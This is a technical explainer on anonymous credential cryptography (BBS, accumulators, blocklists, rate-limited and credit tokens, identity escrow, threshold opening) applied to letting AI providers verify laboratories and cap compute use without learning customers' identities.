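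V = (x₀ + x₁ · m₁ + … + x_n · m_n) · U,

where the xs make up the secret key. To show the credential, the holder multiplies both points by the same new random number. The equation still holds for the new pair, which looks unrelated to the old one. The holder then sends commitments to its attributes, and the provider uses the secret key to confirm that they fit.

Orrù proved that forging an improved version is hard if nobody can find x from the points G, x · G, x² · G and x³ · G. This assumption involves only three powers of x however many credentials the issuer hands out, while the one for BBS adds a power for every signature. The proof covers only attackers who use nothing but the curve's own operations.

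The shared key is a serious drawback when several organisations are involved. A biosafety authority would have to give its key to every AI company that accepted its credentials, and any of those companies could then create credentials for laboratories that do not exist. The design suits an organisation that checks credentials it has issued itself, as the messaging service Signal does for private groups. OpenAI could vet a security researcher by name for its Daybreak programme, then use this design to let the researcher use the model in sessions that it could not link to the application. OpenAI would still hold the researcher's documents, so the design would protect only the usage history.

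### Proofs over documents that already exist

Governments already sign digital documents, but with ordinary signatures. The ISO mdoc format for mobile driver's licences and SD-JWT, a similar format for web credentials, both hide attributes with *salted hashes*. The issuer combines each attribute with a different long random number, called a salt, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. To prove they are over 18, a driver sends the signed list along with that one attribute and its salt. The provider hashes the two together and looks for a match in the list. Without the salts, a provider could discover a hidden nationality by hashing the name of every country and checking which hash is in the list.

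Salted hashes provide selective disclosure but not unlinkability. The list and its signature are the same at every showing, so two providers can match a driver's visits, and the issuer can tell them who the driver is. An issuer can reduce this problem by issuing a batch of single-use copies with different salts. Providers then cannot match visits on their own, but the issuer made the copies and can still recognise them. The driver also cannot prove anything that the issuer did not prepare. If the licence has an entry for being over 18 but none for being over 25, a 30-year-old would have to reveal their date of birth to prove they are over 25.

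A general zero-knowledge proof solves both problems without changing the document. The holder keeps the document secret and proves that it would pass a program's checks. For an American passport, the program would check the government's signature on the data in the chip and confirm that the nationality is American and the passport has not expired. The holder proves every step of this calculation. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya rejected this approach because it required too much computation at the time, but proof systems have since become much faster.

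Passport offices would not need to buy new signing equipment, reissue anything, or even know about the proofs. With BBS, every issuer has to adopt a new kind of signature before anyone can use it. Software for passport proofs could have given Anthropic the nationality check it lacked in June 2026. But a passport doesn't show that a laboratory is licensed to study viruses. To prove that, the laboratory would need the authority to have signed the fact in some digital form.

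The proofs take more computation than a BBS showing because ordinary hash functions mix individual bits in ways that are laborious to express as equations. They also need careful programming, since a program that skips one check may accept a forged document. Orrù notes that systems in this family generally lack a published security analysis. Any hotel or airline that has read a passport's chip may have a copy of its signed data, so a provider also needs evidence that the person making the proof controls the passport.

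Some relevant facts, such as the security work that Daybreak applicants describe, don't appear in any signed document. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for such cases. A language model runs inside a protected area of a processor, reads a user's online accounts, and issues a credential stating only its conclusion, such as that the user knows a lot about espresso machines. The websites don't have to sign anything or otherwise cooperate. Privacy depends on the chip's protections instead of on a mathematical assumption, and other researchers have broken such protections. Applicants can also influence the conclusion. In a test on real Amazon purchases, a simulated cheat with a modest budget could noticeably raise their expertise score by buying the right things.

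### What the issuer's key can give away

A provider checks a showing against the issuer's public key, so it normally learns which issuer signed the credential. If every country's biosafety authority has its own key, the provider can tell which country the laboratory is in, even if the laboratory hides that attribute. An *issuer-hiding* showing prevents this by proving that the signature is valid under one of the keys on the provider's list without revealing which. With a general proof, the holder makes the key another hidden input. For BBS and similar signatures, the provider can sign each public key it accepts, and the holder then proves that it has both a credential and the provider's signature on the matching key. However, a provider that notices abuse then cannot tell which authority has been careless.

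A dishonest issuer could also mark a laboratory by secretly signing its credential with a special key. Every showing by that laboratory would need that key, so a cooperating provider could recognise the laboratory each time. Looker and colleagues warn that the same trick works with the header, which every showing reveals, and with the number and order of the attributes. They recommend that issuers give large groups of holders the same header and pad all credentials to the same length. The holder's software should also check that other holders have received the same key, for example by looking it up in a public record. Even an honest issuer can weaken anonymity by changing keys too often. If it starts a new key every month and only three laboratories renew in March, their anonymity set has only three members.

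Blind RSA has a related weakness: an issuer can construct a faulty public key that leaks information about easy-to-guess messages. Denis and colleagues prevent this by adding 32 random bytes to each message. Unlinkability in all these systems therefore depends on the holder's software as well as the mathematics, and most laboratories would have to trust whoever wrote that software.

### Quantum computers

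A large quantum computer could work out an issuer's secret key from its public key if the issuer used RSA or elliptic curves. Its owner could then forge credentials for any number of laboratories that don't exist. Issuers would have to replace their keys and signature methods before such a computer was built. General proofs are also vulnerable, because an attacker could forge the signature on a passport and then make a valid proof about the forged passport.

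The anonymity of past showings is safer. Looker and colleagues state that a BBS proof hides the signature and the undisclosed attributes even from an attacker with unlimited computing power and the issuer's secret key. The small example modulo 11 illustrates why, since other credentials could have produced the same three numbers and the numbers therefore cannot identify the one used. A government that stores today's showings could not use a future quantum computer to work out from the proofs which laboratory made them.

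Not every design has this protection. According to Orrù, the anonymity of the original keyed-verification credential from 2014 depends on a problem, related to discrete logarithms, that a quantum computer could solve. Orrù's improved version removes this weakness. Extra features can bring the weakness back, because the serial numbers that limit a credential's use may come from a formula that a quantum computer could reverse.

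### One showing by the laboratory

Suppose the biosafety authority has given the virus laboratory a BBS credential with six attributes: its name, its country, its safety level, its field of research, the expiry date and a secret key that only the laboratory knows. The model's maker requires a credential from this authority, a safety level of at least three and an expiry date in the future. It sends these conditions to the laboratory with a fresh random value.

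The laboratory's software picks r₁ and r₂ and computes the three disguised points. It commits to the safety level and the expiry date and prepares a range proof for each. Then it hashes all of this with the maker's random value to obtain the challenge, and computes a response for every number it wants to hide. The main proof is 464 bytes, not counting the commitments and range proofs. The laboratory also sends the header, which is the same for all four hundred laboratories. It doesn't send the signature or any of the six attributes.

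The maker tests the points with a pairing, checks the responses and the range proofs, and confirms that the laboratory used the new random value. It then knows that the laboratory is approved by the authority, is at safety level three or above, and holds a valid credential, but not which laboratory it is. The authority plays no part in the showing and does not find out that it took place. If the laboratory returns the next day, it will send different points, and the maker will not be able to tell from the proof whether it has dealt with that laboratory before.

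The maker may recognise the laboratory in other ways. It can see the request's network address, unless the laboratory hides it with a relay such as Tor. If the laboratory logs in to an ordinary account or pays with a credit card in its own name, the proof no longer hides its identity. The maker also reads every question. It cannot, however, tell the laboratory from a thief who has copied its credential and secret key.

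## Withdrawing a credential and limiting its use

The biosafety authority may want to cancel a laboratory's credential because the laboratory has lost its licence or because a thief has copied its secret key. The authority knows which credential to cancel, but the model's maker cannot recognise that credential when somebody shows it. Expiry dates, status lists and accumulators deal with this case. The maker may also want to shut out a customer who asks dangerous questions. It has the customer's showing but not their name, and the authority could not match the showing to a laboratory either. Blocklists work on showings like this that nobody can identify. Limits on use cap what any one credential can do, so they require no decision about a particular customer.

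### Expiry and status lists

The simplest way to withdraw a credential is to let it expire. If the authority issues credentials for a month at a time, a laboratory that loses its licence on the third of the month can keep using the model for about four weeks. Daily credentials cut the delay to a day at most. But the authority would then have to issue 146,000 credentials a year, instead of 4,800, to its four hundred laboratories. If its server failed, every laboratory would lose access by the next day.

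Slamanig (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*, warns that frequent reissue can also undo anonymity. If one laboratory collects a new credential at 9:00 and an anonymous customer appears at 9:01, the authority and the maker can compare logs and make a good guess that the customer is that laboratory. The risk is greatest when the holder fetches a token during the visit. *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer part 2* (2026) points out that fetching tokens this way also locks everyone out whenever the issuer is offline. Holders can protect themselves by collecting credentials well before they need them.

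Tokens made with blind signatures usually expire when the issuer changes its key. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes such a system, in which people show an issuer a government identity credential and receive a batch of tokens to use on websites. If the government cancels the credential, the person cannot collect another batch, but the tokens they already hold work until the next key change. Changing keys more often would shorten this delay but also shrink the anonymity sets. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has been working on an alternative, an extension that lets a token carry its own expiry date. It invited final comments on the extension in July 2026 (*WG Last Call*, 2026).

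A status list is a public string of zeros and ones with one digit per credential. The credential contains its position in the list, say 217, and the provider refuses the customer if the 217th digit is 1. A list for four hundred laboratories takes 50 bytes, and a withdrawal takes effect as soon as the provider downloads the latest version. But every provider that sees 217 knows it is dealing with the same laboratory, and the authority can look up which one. If a provider asks the authority about a single entry, the authority also learns which service the laboratory is using at that moment. Downloading the whole list avoids this because, as Porcelli notes, the operator then learns only that somebody fetched it. Hiding the position from the provider is harder, because the laboratory would have to prove that its digit is 0 without revealing which digit is its own. An accumulator makes such a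 proof short.

### Accumulators

An accumulator compresses the list of valid credentials into one number. Josh Benaloh and Michael de Mare introduced the idea in 1993, and Camenisch and Lysyanskaya adapted it to anonymous credentials in 2002. In their design, the authority gives each laboratory a different prime number e and signs it as an attribute. It then raises a starting number u to every laboratory's prime in turn, modulo n, the product of two secret primes. The result, v, is the accumulator. Each laboratory also receives a *witness* w, which is u raised to the primes of all the other laboratories, so raising w to the laboratory's own prime gives v.

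With n = 33, u = 2 and three laboratories whose primes are 3, 7 and 13, the accumulator is 8. The witness of the laboratory with prime 3 is 2, because 2³ = 8. Suppose the laboratory with prime 7 loses its licence:

1. Remove: the authority uses its secret primes to compute the seventh root of 8 modulo 33, which is 17. It publishes 17 as the new accumulator v′, together with the removed prime.
2. Update: the laboratory with prime 3 finds whole numbers a and b such that 3a + 7b = 1, here a = −2 and b = 1. Its new witness is w^b · v′^a, or 2 divided twice by 17. Dividing by 17 modulo 33 is the same as multiplying by 2, so the new witness is 8.
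3. Prove: the laboratory proves in zero knowledge that it knows a witness and a prime with w^e = v′, and that the same prime is in its signed credential. The equation holds because 8³ = 512 leaves a remainder of 17.

The laboratory that lost its licence cannot do the update, because 7a + 7b is always a multiple of 7 and so never equals 1. With numbers of realistic size, finding a witness in some other way would break the strong RSA assumption.

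The maker checks one proof of fixed size however many laboratories the authority has removed, and learns only that the customer's credential is still valid. The laboratories do most of the computation, because each must process every removal made since it last went online. A withdrawal takes effect when the authority publishes the new accumulator value, if the maker accepts only the latest one. If the maker also accepts old values, a laboratory that has not updated for months will be easy to recognise by its old value. Some accumulators can also prove that an item is absent, so the issuer can list only the withdrawn credentials. Derler and Hanser (2015) adapted one that Microsoft had used in its U-Prove credentials.

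None of this helps when the authority doesn't know which prime to remove.

### Blocking a customer nobody can identify

A blocklist lets the maker refuse a customer it knows only from a past showing. Each credential contains a secret key K that the issuer signed without seeing. The method uses a *pseudorandom function* (PRF), which turns a key and an input into a random-looking number and always gives the same number for the same key and input. *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer* (2026) describes the procedure:

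1. For each showing, the provider sends the customer a new label, bsn.
2. The customer returns the serial number SN = PRF(K, bsn) and proves that it used the key in its credential.
3. If the customer misbehaves, the provider adds the pair (bsn, SN) to its blocklist.
4. From then on, every customer must prove that SN_i ≠ PRF(K, bsn_i) for each of the M pairs on the list.

The banned customer cannot give the last proof, because its key produces the listed number. A thief with a copy of the credential fails for the same reason. The ban takes effect the next time the credential is shown, and the provider does not need help from the issuer or anyone else.

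Honest customers must do more work as M grows. If each inequality took a tenth of a millisecond to prove, a list of 100 entries would add a hundredth of a second to every showing. Belgium's revocation list for national identity cards once had more than 375,000 entries, and a blocklist that long would add more than 37 seconds.

A dishonest provider can also use a blocklist to link visits. It adds one earlier use of a credential to the list and checks whether the current customer does not complete the proof of not being on it. A customer's software should therefore check the list before proving anything, and accept only a list that the provider has published for everyone.

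An earlier system, Nymble, let websites block anonymous visitors without learning their network addresses, but it relied on outside servers that could together link a visitor's activity. Two designs from 2007 removed that dependence. Patrick Tsang, Man Ho Au, Apu Kapadia and Sean Smith designed blacklistable anonymous credentials (BLAC) for websites, and Ernie Brickell and Jiangtao Li of Intel designed Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) for computer chips. With EPID, a chip proves that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. If an attacker extracts a chip's key and publishes it, anyone can test whether a showing was made with that key. If only a suspicious showing is available, every other chip proves that it did not produce that showing. EPID and a related scheme in security chips have reached billions of devices, according to Slamanig, but neither supports attributes such as a licence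 class.

Later designs moved or reduced the work. In PEREA (Tsang and colleagues, 2008), a customer proves only that none of its most recent showings, say the last 20, is on the list. The provider's work no longer depends on the length of the list, but the provider must notice misconduct before the customer has made another 20 showings. SNARKBlock (Michael Rosenberg, Mary Maller and Ian Miers, 2022) has no such deadline. The customer proves in advance that it is not in large blocks of the list and reuses those proofs in disguised form, so the provider's checking time rises only slightly when the list doubles. The customer must still process each new entry once.

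A provider can use much less computation if it is willing to give up some unlinkability. If it uses the same label all day, a returning customer sends the same serial number each time, and the provider can look the number up in a table. The provider can then also link each customer's questions from that day.

### Limiting the number of showings

A blocklist works only after somebody has noticed a problem. A use limit applies from the start, and the customer's secret key can enforce it too. Suppose the maker allows each laboratory N showings a day. For each one, the laboratory computes

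SN = PRF(K, date, i)

where i is a counter. It sends the serial number with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the key in its credential, today's date, and some whole number i from 0 to N − 1. The maker learns neither K nor i. It stores the serial number and refuses any showing that repeats one.

Because i has only N permitted values, each key can produce at most N serial numbers a day. A laboratory that tries to show its credential an (N + 1)th time that day must reuse a value of i, and the PRF then produces a serial number the maker has already stored. The next day's date produces a new set of N numbers, and the maker can delete the old ones. With 400 laboratories and a limit of 1,000 showings a day each, the maker would store at most 400,000 numbers, or about 13 megabytes at 32 bytes each.

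Customers who stay within the limit lose no anonymity, because their serial numbers all look random and unrelated. Exceeding the limit means repeating a number, which links two showings of the credential. In a stricter version from 2006, by Camenisch, Lysyanskaya and three colleagues, it also reveals the customer's identity.

The limit also reduces the value of a stolen credential, because the thief and the owner share the same N numbers. When the owner's software tries a number that the thief has already used, the maker rejects the number. The owner then knows that somebody has copied the credential, and can ask the authority to cancel it.

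### Rate-limited credentials and credit tokens

Yun and Wood (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, specify a fast version of this idea, known as ARC. It uses the keyed-verification credentials of the previous section, so the provider needs the issuer's secret key. The provider chooses a *context*, such as its own name and the current month, and a limit for that context. The serial number is the point

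t = H(context) / (k + i),

where H turns the context into a point on the curve, k is the customer's secret and i is the counter. A customer can send many showings at once, because none depends on the reply to another. The drawback, according to Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), is that nobody can revoke an ARC credential once it is issued. Even a customer that the provider has caught can use up the rest of its allowance.

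*Late binding with PQ privacy* (Patton, 2026) explains how a quantum computer could break ARC's anonymity. An attacker who recovered k + i from each stored serial number might find two values that differ by 385. If the limit was 1,000, both values almost certainly came from the same customer, because different customers' secrets are vastly further apart than that. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) adapted ARC to Privacy Pass, the IETF's standard for anonymous tokens. The working group dropped ARC in July 2026 because it could not find an attractive version that would stop a quantum computer from linking showings.

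Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT; Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) do not have this weakness. Each token contains a hidden balance and a hidden serial number. To spend 30 of 1,000 credits, a customer reveals the serial number and proves that the balance is at least 30. The provider checks that the number is new and signs another token, with a balance of 970 and a new serial number, without seeing either value. It learns only that somebody spent 30 credits. The issuer saw the first serial number only inside a commitment, which hides it even from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

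The customer cannot spend more credits until the new token arrives. This prevents parallel requests, but it lets the provider cut a customer off by withholding the token. Cloudflare suggests a milder response, in which the provider deducts more credits for suspicious requests so that an attacker runs out sooner. This would suit a model developer, who may become suspicious only after several questions. The developer would still have to decide how many credits to deduct for each request without knowing what the customer had asked before.

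Work on both designs has continued. *Everlasting Anonymous Rate-Limited Tokens* (Chairattana-Apirom, Döttling and colleagues, 2025) describes a limited-use credential whose showings cannot be linked to one another, even by an attacker with unlimited computing power. Some of its parameters grow with the total number of tokens, but the work needed to produce each token does not. Rosenberg and Orrù proposed replacing ARC's formula with a random polynomial, whose values reveal nothing about one another until the customer exceeds the limit. According to Patton, the computation grows in proportion to the limit, which makes the method impractical for large allowances. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) extends the idea behind ACT. Another organisation vouches for an anonymous customer, and the provider then adjusts its trust in that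 customer according to their behaviour.

### A monthly compute budget at three clouds

The same counting method could limit how much computing power a company uses across several cloud providers. Suppose a licensing authority allows a company 1,000 units a month, each worth 10²² operations, for a total of 10²⁵. The authority checks the company's papers and signs a credential containing a hidden key K. Each unit has the serial number PRF(K, month, i), with i between 0 and 999. The company spends its December allowance at three clouds:

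| Cloud | Values of i | Units | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0–299 | 300 | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| B | 300–749 | 450 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| C | 750–999 | 250 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Before starting a job, each cloud checks the proofs and enters the serial numbers in a list that all three share. If the company then asks cloud A for one more unit, it must reuse a value of i, which produces a serial number already on the list. The key can produce only 1,000 different serial numbers for December, and the clouds accept each one only once, so the company cannot exceed 1,000 × 10²² = 10²⁵ operations. No cloud needs the company's name to enforce this limit, but each must still meter the job to make sure that it uses no more operations than the submitted units allow.

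If the company sends unit 0 to clouds A and B at the same moment, the list must accept one entry and reject the other before either job starts. The proofs would add little delay. Cloudflare measured 0.74 milliseconds to produce an ARC showing, so producing 1,000 would take less than a second. But ARC would require the authority to trust all three clouds with its secret key. A version that the clouds can check with a public key would take longer, but the extra time would hardly matter for a job that runs for days.

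Without a shared list, the company can spend units 0 to 999 at each cloud and reach 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Putting the cloud's name into the serial number, as an ARC context might, causes the same problem even if the clouds share a list, because the company then gets 1,000 different serial numbers at each cloud. The company can also get around the limit by using any cloud outside the scheme.

The limit also fails if the company obtains several credentials. Five subsidiaries, each with its own key, could together use 5 × 10²⁵ operations without repeating a number, so the cloud providers could not detect it. Only the authority can prevent this, by finding out who owns each applicant.

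The list's operator sees which cloud submitted each serial number and when. It can tell that 300 numbers arriving together probably belong to one job, but the numbers do not link that job to the company's jobs elsewhere. However, so few companies buy on this scale that the size and timing of a job may be enough to identify its owner.

### Theft, lending and sale

Hardware binding, which keeps the secret key in a chip, stops a thief from stealing a credential just by copying files, but it is only as strong as the weakest device the system accepts. *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer* notes that the security chips in Android phones range from very good to poor. An attacker who extracts the key from one poor phone can make unlimited copies of the credential, and without a use limit no provider could tell those copies from honest customers' credentials. A provider could demand proof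 of the device's model and reject weak models, but each customer would then be anonymous only among owners of the same model. If the issuer checks the model when it issues the credential, the provider does not need to see it.

A bound credential does not stop its holder from lending the whole device. Slamanig describes a proposal for a separate hardware token that displays the holder's photograph, which works when somebody can compare the picture with the person. An AI company dealing with a distant laboratory cannot make that comparison. A credential can also store a fingerprint or face template as an attribute, but Slamanig considers this best suited to controlling entry to buildings.

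Designers can also discourage people from sharing credentials. In Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's 2001 system, anyone who shared one credential had to share all their others. *Non-Transferable Anonymous Tokens by Secret Binding* (Durak, Marco and Talayhan, 2024) describes a scheme that ties each token to a valuable secret, which the holder must know to use the token. A laboratory that sold its tokens would have to give the buyer that secret, which might be the key to its bank account.

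Kretzler and Li (2025), in *No Honor Among Crooks*, found that the seller can get around this deterrent by keeping the secret and helping the buyer each time the buyer uses a token. To counter this, their protocol lets the buyer exploit that help to steal the secret without the seller noticing, which makes helping as dangerous as handing the secret over. The deterrent works only if the seller distrusts the buyer, and two laboratories run by the same people have little to fear from each other. Slamanig also thinks sharing a valuable secret is hard to arrange in practice. The provider learns nothing extra, but the issuer has to make sure the secret is valuable and may learn which account or key it belongs to.

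Credit tokens make resale easier. The recipient of an ACT token can spend zero credits to exchange it for a fresh one, which makes the seller's copy unusable. Schlesinger and Katz present this as a way to transfer tokens safely, but it would also protect a buyer on a black market. A dishonest laboratory can also sell access without transferring a token, by submitting a stranger's questions to the model and passing on the answers. A use limit caps how many answers the laboratory can sell.

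### One credential per person

Limiting the use of each credential does little if a customer can get unlimited credentials. The personhood credentials that Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed in 2024 address this by allowing each person at most one credential from each issuer. a16z crypto's *On AI & personhood credentials* quotes their view that such a system need not cover the whole world or use biometrics. The issuer could instead check an existing identity document, but it would have to keep a record of applicants, as OpenAI must for its one-account rule, so applicants would give up some anonymity to the issuer.

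The limit is weaker when a website accepts more than one issuer. In Porcelli's system, each issuer gives a person k tokens per period, so a website that accepts three issuers may admit the same person 3k times. Porcelli's ideal version replaces the tokens with one pseudonym per person on each site, which makes k equal to 1 but lets the site link that person's visits during the period. Porcelli would base the limit on the digital identity wallets that European Union countries are due to offer by the end of 2026. The current wallet design doesn't support the limit, because a user can delete a pseudonym, create another, and collect k more tokens.

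A limit per person does little to restrict access to computing power, since a company with 500 employees could gather 500 personhood credentials. A compute licence needs a limit per organisation, but the issuer can't use passports or a population register to tell when two companies are really one.

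## Naming a customer after misuse

A blocklist lets the model's maker refuse a customer, and some prototypes also confiscate the customer's deposit. Neither measure helps the police identify someone who asked for help with a weapon, or helps an injured person identify whom to sue. For that, somebody must be able to *open* the showing, which means recovering the identity behind it. *Differential Trust* (2026), which presents an anonymous credential system with several issuers, acknowledges that providers may be unable to hold individual users accountable for abuse.

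Kilian and Petrank (1997), in *Identity Escrow*, proposed that customers give the provider information that only an authorised third party can use to identify them. Their example is an automated parking garage. Normally the owner only needs to know that a driver is allowed to enter, but if somebody is murdered there one night, the owner and the police have good reason to ask who was inside.

### An encrypted identity in every showing

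Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures, which let any member of a group sign a message anonymously on the group's behalf. An authority with a special key can identify the signer. *Short Group Signatures*, by Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, describes a version whose signatures are only 192 bytes long. Today's BBS credentials developed from that version.

As in a BBS signature, each member's credential contains a different point, here A = P / (x + e). The opening authority picks two secret numbers, s₁ and s₂, and publishes points U, V and H such that s₁ · U = s₂ · V = H. A showing then works as follows:

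1. Encrypt: the customer picks new random numbers r₁ and r₂ and sends T₁ = r₁ · U, T₂ = r₂ · V and T₃ = A + (r₁ + r₂) · H.
2. Prove: the customer proves in zero knowledge that it formed T₁ and T₂ correctly, and that it knows an e for which the point hidden in T₃ satisfies the issuer's equation. It includes its question to the model in the hash that produces the challenge, so the proof also serves as a signature on the question.
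3. Verify: the provider checks the proof with a pairing and stores it with the question.
4. Open: if a dispute arises, the authority checks the proof again and computes T₃ − s₁ · T₁ − s₂ · T₂. Because s₁ · T₁ = r₁ · H and s₂ · T₂ = r₂ · H, the random parts cancel and leave A. The authority looks up A in the issuer's list of members.

In the earlier example modulo 11, the credential had A = 7. Let s₁ = 2, s₂ = 3, U = 3, V = 2 and H = 6. With r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 5, the customer sends 1, 10 and 6. The authority computes 6 − 2 × 1 − 3 × 10 = −26, which is 7 modulo 11.

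Without the proof in step 2, a dishonest laboratory could encrypt a rival's point, or a meaningless one, and nobody would notice until the authority tried to open the showing. Signing the question also protects the customer, because the maker cannot attach the showing to a question the laboratory never asked. In the basic scheme, however, the issuer knows every member's credential and could use one to frame its holder. Boneh and colleagues sketch an extension that prevents this.

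The issuer and the opening authority hold different keys, so the issuer cannot open showings and the authority cannot create credentials. The authority still needs the issuer's list to turn A into a name. Kilian and Petrank noticed the same dependence in a similar scheme. This dependence gives the customer extra protection, but nobody can open a showing if the issuer refuses to help or no longer exists.

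*Practical Verifiable Encryption and Decryption of Discrete Logarithms* (Camenisch and Shoup, 2003) gave a more general method. A laboratory could commit to its registration number, prove that the commitment matches the signed attribute, encrypt the number, and prove that the ciphertext contains the committed number. The authority can later prove that it decrypted correctly, which stops it from naming the wrong laboratory. It can also prove only whether a particular laboratory made a showing, so a court with a single suspect would learn nothing more if the answer was no.

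Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's 2001 system made the encrypted identity optional and let the customer specify, for each transaction, when the authority could decrypt it. A customer who chose unconditional anonymity could never be named, but a provider worried about biological weapons would probably turn that customer away.

Adding an encrypted identity also removes the lasting protection that a plain BBS proof gives past showings. Someone with a quantum computer could compute s₁ and s₂ from the public points and then decrypt the identity in every showing the provider had stored.

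### Splitting the key among trustees

Instead of trusting one authority, designers can require t of n trustees to cooperate. If any two trustees should suffice, the designers choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret key and give each trustee a different point on it. Two points determine the line, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. Curves of higher degree require three or more trustees. To open a showing, each cooperating trustee applies its share to that showing's ciphertext and hands over only the result, so nobody reassembles the key and the other showings stay closed. *Verifiable Encryption and Applications to Group Signatures and Signature Sharing* (Camenisch and Damgård, 1998) had already extended verifiable encryption to groups of trustees.

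Suppose three of five trustees must agree to an opening. A thief has to steal three shares, and any three trustees can block an opening by refusing. But if all five are departments of one ministry, the minister can force an opening with a single instruction. If they are instead a court, a university, a data-protection authority, a scientific academy and a civil-liberties group, a minister could not simply instruct them, but one new law could compel all five. With trustees in five countries, no government could force an opening alone, but an urgent investigation would have to pass through three legal systems, and three unfriendly governments could stop it.

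China has built a system that divides records between institutions instead of dividing a key. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national registry for AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, which was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security knows which person belongs to a reference number, and the State Information Center, a separate government body, knows which agents belong to that number. To trace an agent, a legal authority compels the Center to hand over the number and then compels the ministry to name the person. A thief who broke into only one database could not link an agent to a person, but the Chinese state can compel both agencies. He, Shan and colleagues, some of whom work for the system's operators, acknowledge this and concede that a threshold of trustees would resist abuse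 better, but add that a government would probably appoint those trustees too.

Public logs can show how often trustees use their power. In *VeilAudit* (2025), a design for blockchains, a committee must receive evidence and vote on the blockchain before it decrypts an identity. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) assigns registration, collection, dispute resolution and decryption to different bodies, and has the collector and trustees audit the log of accepted records. But a log contains only the openings that trustees choose to make through it, so three dishonest trustees could combine their results in private. In China each agency can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs, because anyone who did so would hold both halves of the link.

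### Tickets that expose a cheat

Some designs need no opening authority, because the customer's own misuse reveals who they are. Chaum, Fiat and Naor invented one in *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (1990) for digital coins that a shop could accept without contacting the bank. Each coin contains many pairs of strings. In each pair, one string is random and the other is that string combined with the customer's account number. If the account number is 0110 and the random string is 1011, the second string is 1101, with a 1 wherever the account number and the random string differ. Either string in a pair looks random alone, but anyone who has both can recover the account number.

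To check that the coin contains the account number, the bank asks the customer to prepare, say, 40 pairs of strings, inspects 20 chosen at random, and signs the other 20 without seeing them. When the customer pays, the shop sends 20 random bits, each of which determines which string of a pair the customer must reveal. If the customer spends the same coin at a second shop, that shop will almost certainly send different bits (the chance of a match is about one in a million). The bank then receives both strings of at least one pair and can identify the account.

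Chaum and colleagues found two weaknesses in this basic scheme. A customer could conspire with the second shop to submit a copy of the first shop's record, so the researchers gave each shop its own fixed challenge. The bank could also invent evidence against a customer, since it knows every account number. To prevent this, they had the customer sign hidden random values that only double spending would reveal.

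The *rate-limiting nullifier* (nullifier is another word for serial number) replaces the pairs of strings with a line. The customer has a secret key k, and its software derives a second number, a, from k and the ticket's number. To send a message, the software hashes the message to get x and computes

y = k + a · x.

It sends x, y, the ticket's serial number and a zero-knowledge proof that it used the key in its credential. One message gives the provider one point on the line, which fits every possible k. A second message on the same ticket gives another point, and then

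a = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁) and k = y₁ − a · x₁.

For example, let k = 7 and a = 3, with all arithmetic modulo 17. A message with x = 2 gives y = 7 + 3 × 2 = 13. The provider learns nothing about k from this message alone, since k = 1 and a = 6 would also give 13. A second message with x = 5 gives y = 7 + 3 × 5 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. The provider can then compute a = (5 − 13) / (5 − 2) = −8/3. Modulo 17, −8 is the same as 9, so a = 9/3 = 3 and k = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7.

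The issuer can match the key k to a laboratory only if it recorded something derived from k, such as the point k · G, when it issued the credential. Anyone who learns k can also recompute the serial numbers of the laboratory's other tickets and pick out its past showings. In Chaum's basic cash scheme, by contrast, a cheat's other coins stay untraceable.

Self-revealing tickets would suit the three clouds that share a monthly compute budget. The clouds could start jobs without waiting for a shared list and compare serial numbers afterwards. A company that spent a unit twice would already have used too much computing power, but the clouds could identify it.

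The same mechanism can expose honest customers. If a thief copies a laboratory's credential and uses a ticket that the laboratory has already used, the two messages reveal the laboratory's key. A faulty program would also reveal the key if it edited a message before resending it on the same ticket.

### The issuer's own file

With a fully unlinkable credential, the biosafety authority cannot match a showing to a laboratory. This rules out the simplest plan, which is for the authority to keep the laboratories' names on file and release one when a court orders it. The court could order every laboratory to hand over its records, but that would expose 399 innocent laboratories to find the culprit.

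The file is useful only if each showing contains something the authority can recognise. In the Chinese system this is the agent's public identifier, which is the same at every service, so services that pool their records can track an agent across them. A separate pseudonym for each provider would prevent this, although each provider could still link one laboratory's visits. An encrypted identity avoids both kinds of linking but requires an opening key to reveal it.

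An accurate file may still lead to the wrong person. He and colleagues expect a black market in which people are paid to register agents for others. Because the system checks each person's identity only once, one paid stand-in could register any number of agents. A laboratory that rents out its credential creates the same problem under every design.

| Design | Who can open | Trigger | Are past showings exposed? | Who could abuse it |
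|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single opening authority | The holder of the opening key | A request the authority accepts, or a court order | Only the one submitted, but the key fits all of them | The authority, a thief, or a government that can compel it |
| Trustees | Any t of n trustees | Agreement among t trustees | Only the one submitted, unless t trustees collude | Any t trustees, or a government with power over t of them |
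| Self-revealing ticket | Anyone with both messages, plus the issuer for the name | Two different messages on one ticket | Yes with a rate-limiting nullifier, no with Chaum's basic cash | A thief who reuses the victim's ticket |
| Issuer's file | The issuer, using the provider's records | A court order or the contract's terms | All those under the same identifier | The issuer and provider together, or a government that can compel both |

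### Deciding that a request was harmful

Software can check whether a customer has used a ticket twice, but a person has to judge whether a question about how a virus spreads belongs to vaccine research or to a weapons project. The maker sees the question first, but it may also compete with the laboratory, so it should not hold the opening key. If trustees judge the request instead, they must read it, and they may learn little from a single question. If the laboratory spread a dangerous project over fifty harmless-looking questions, the trustees would have to open many showings to find the pattern, including those of innocent laboratories.

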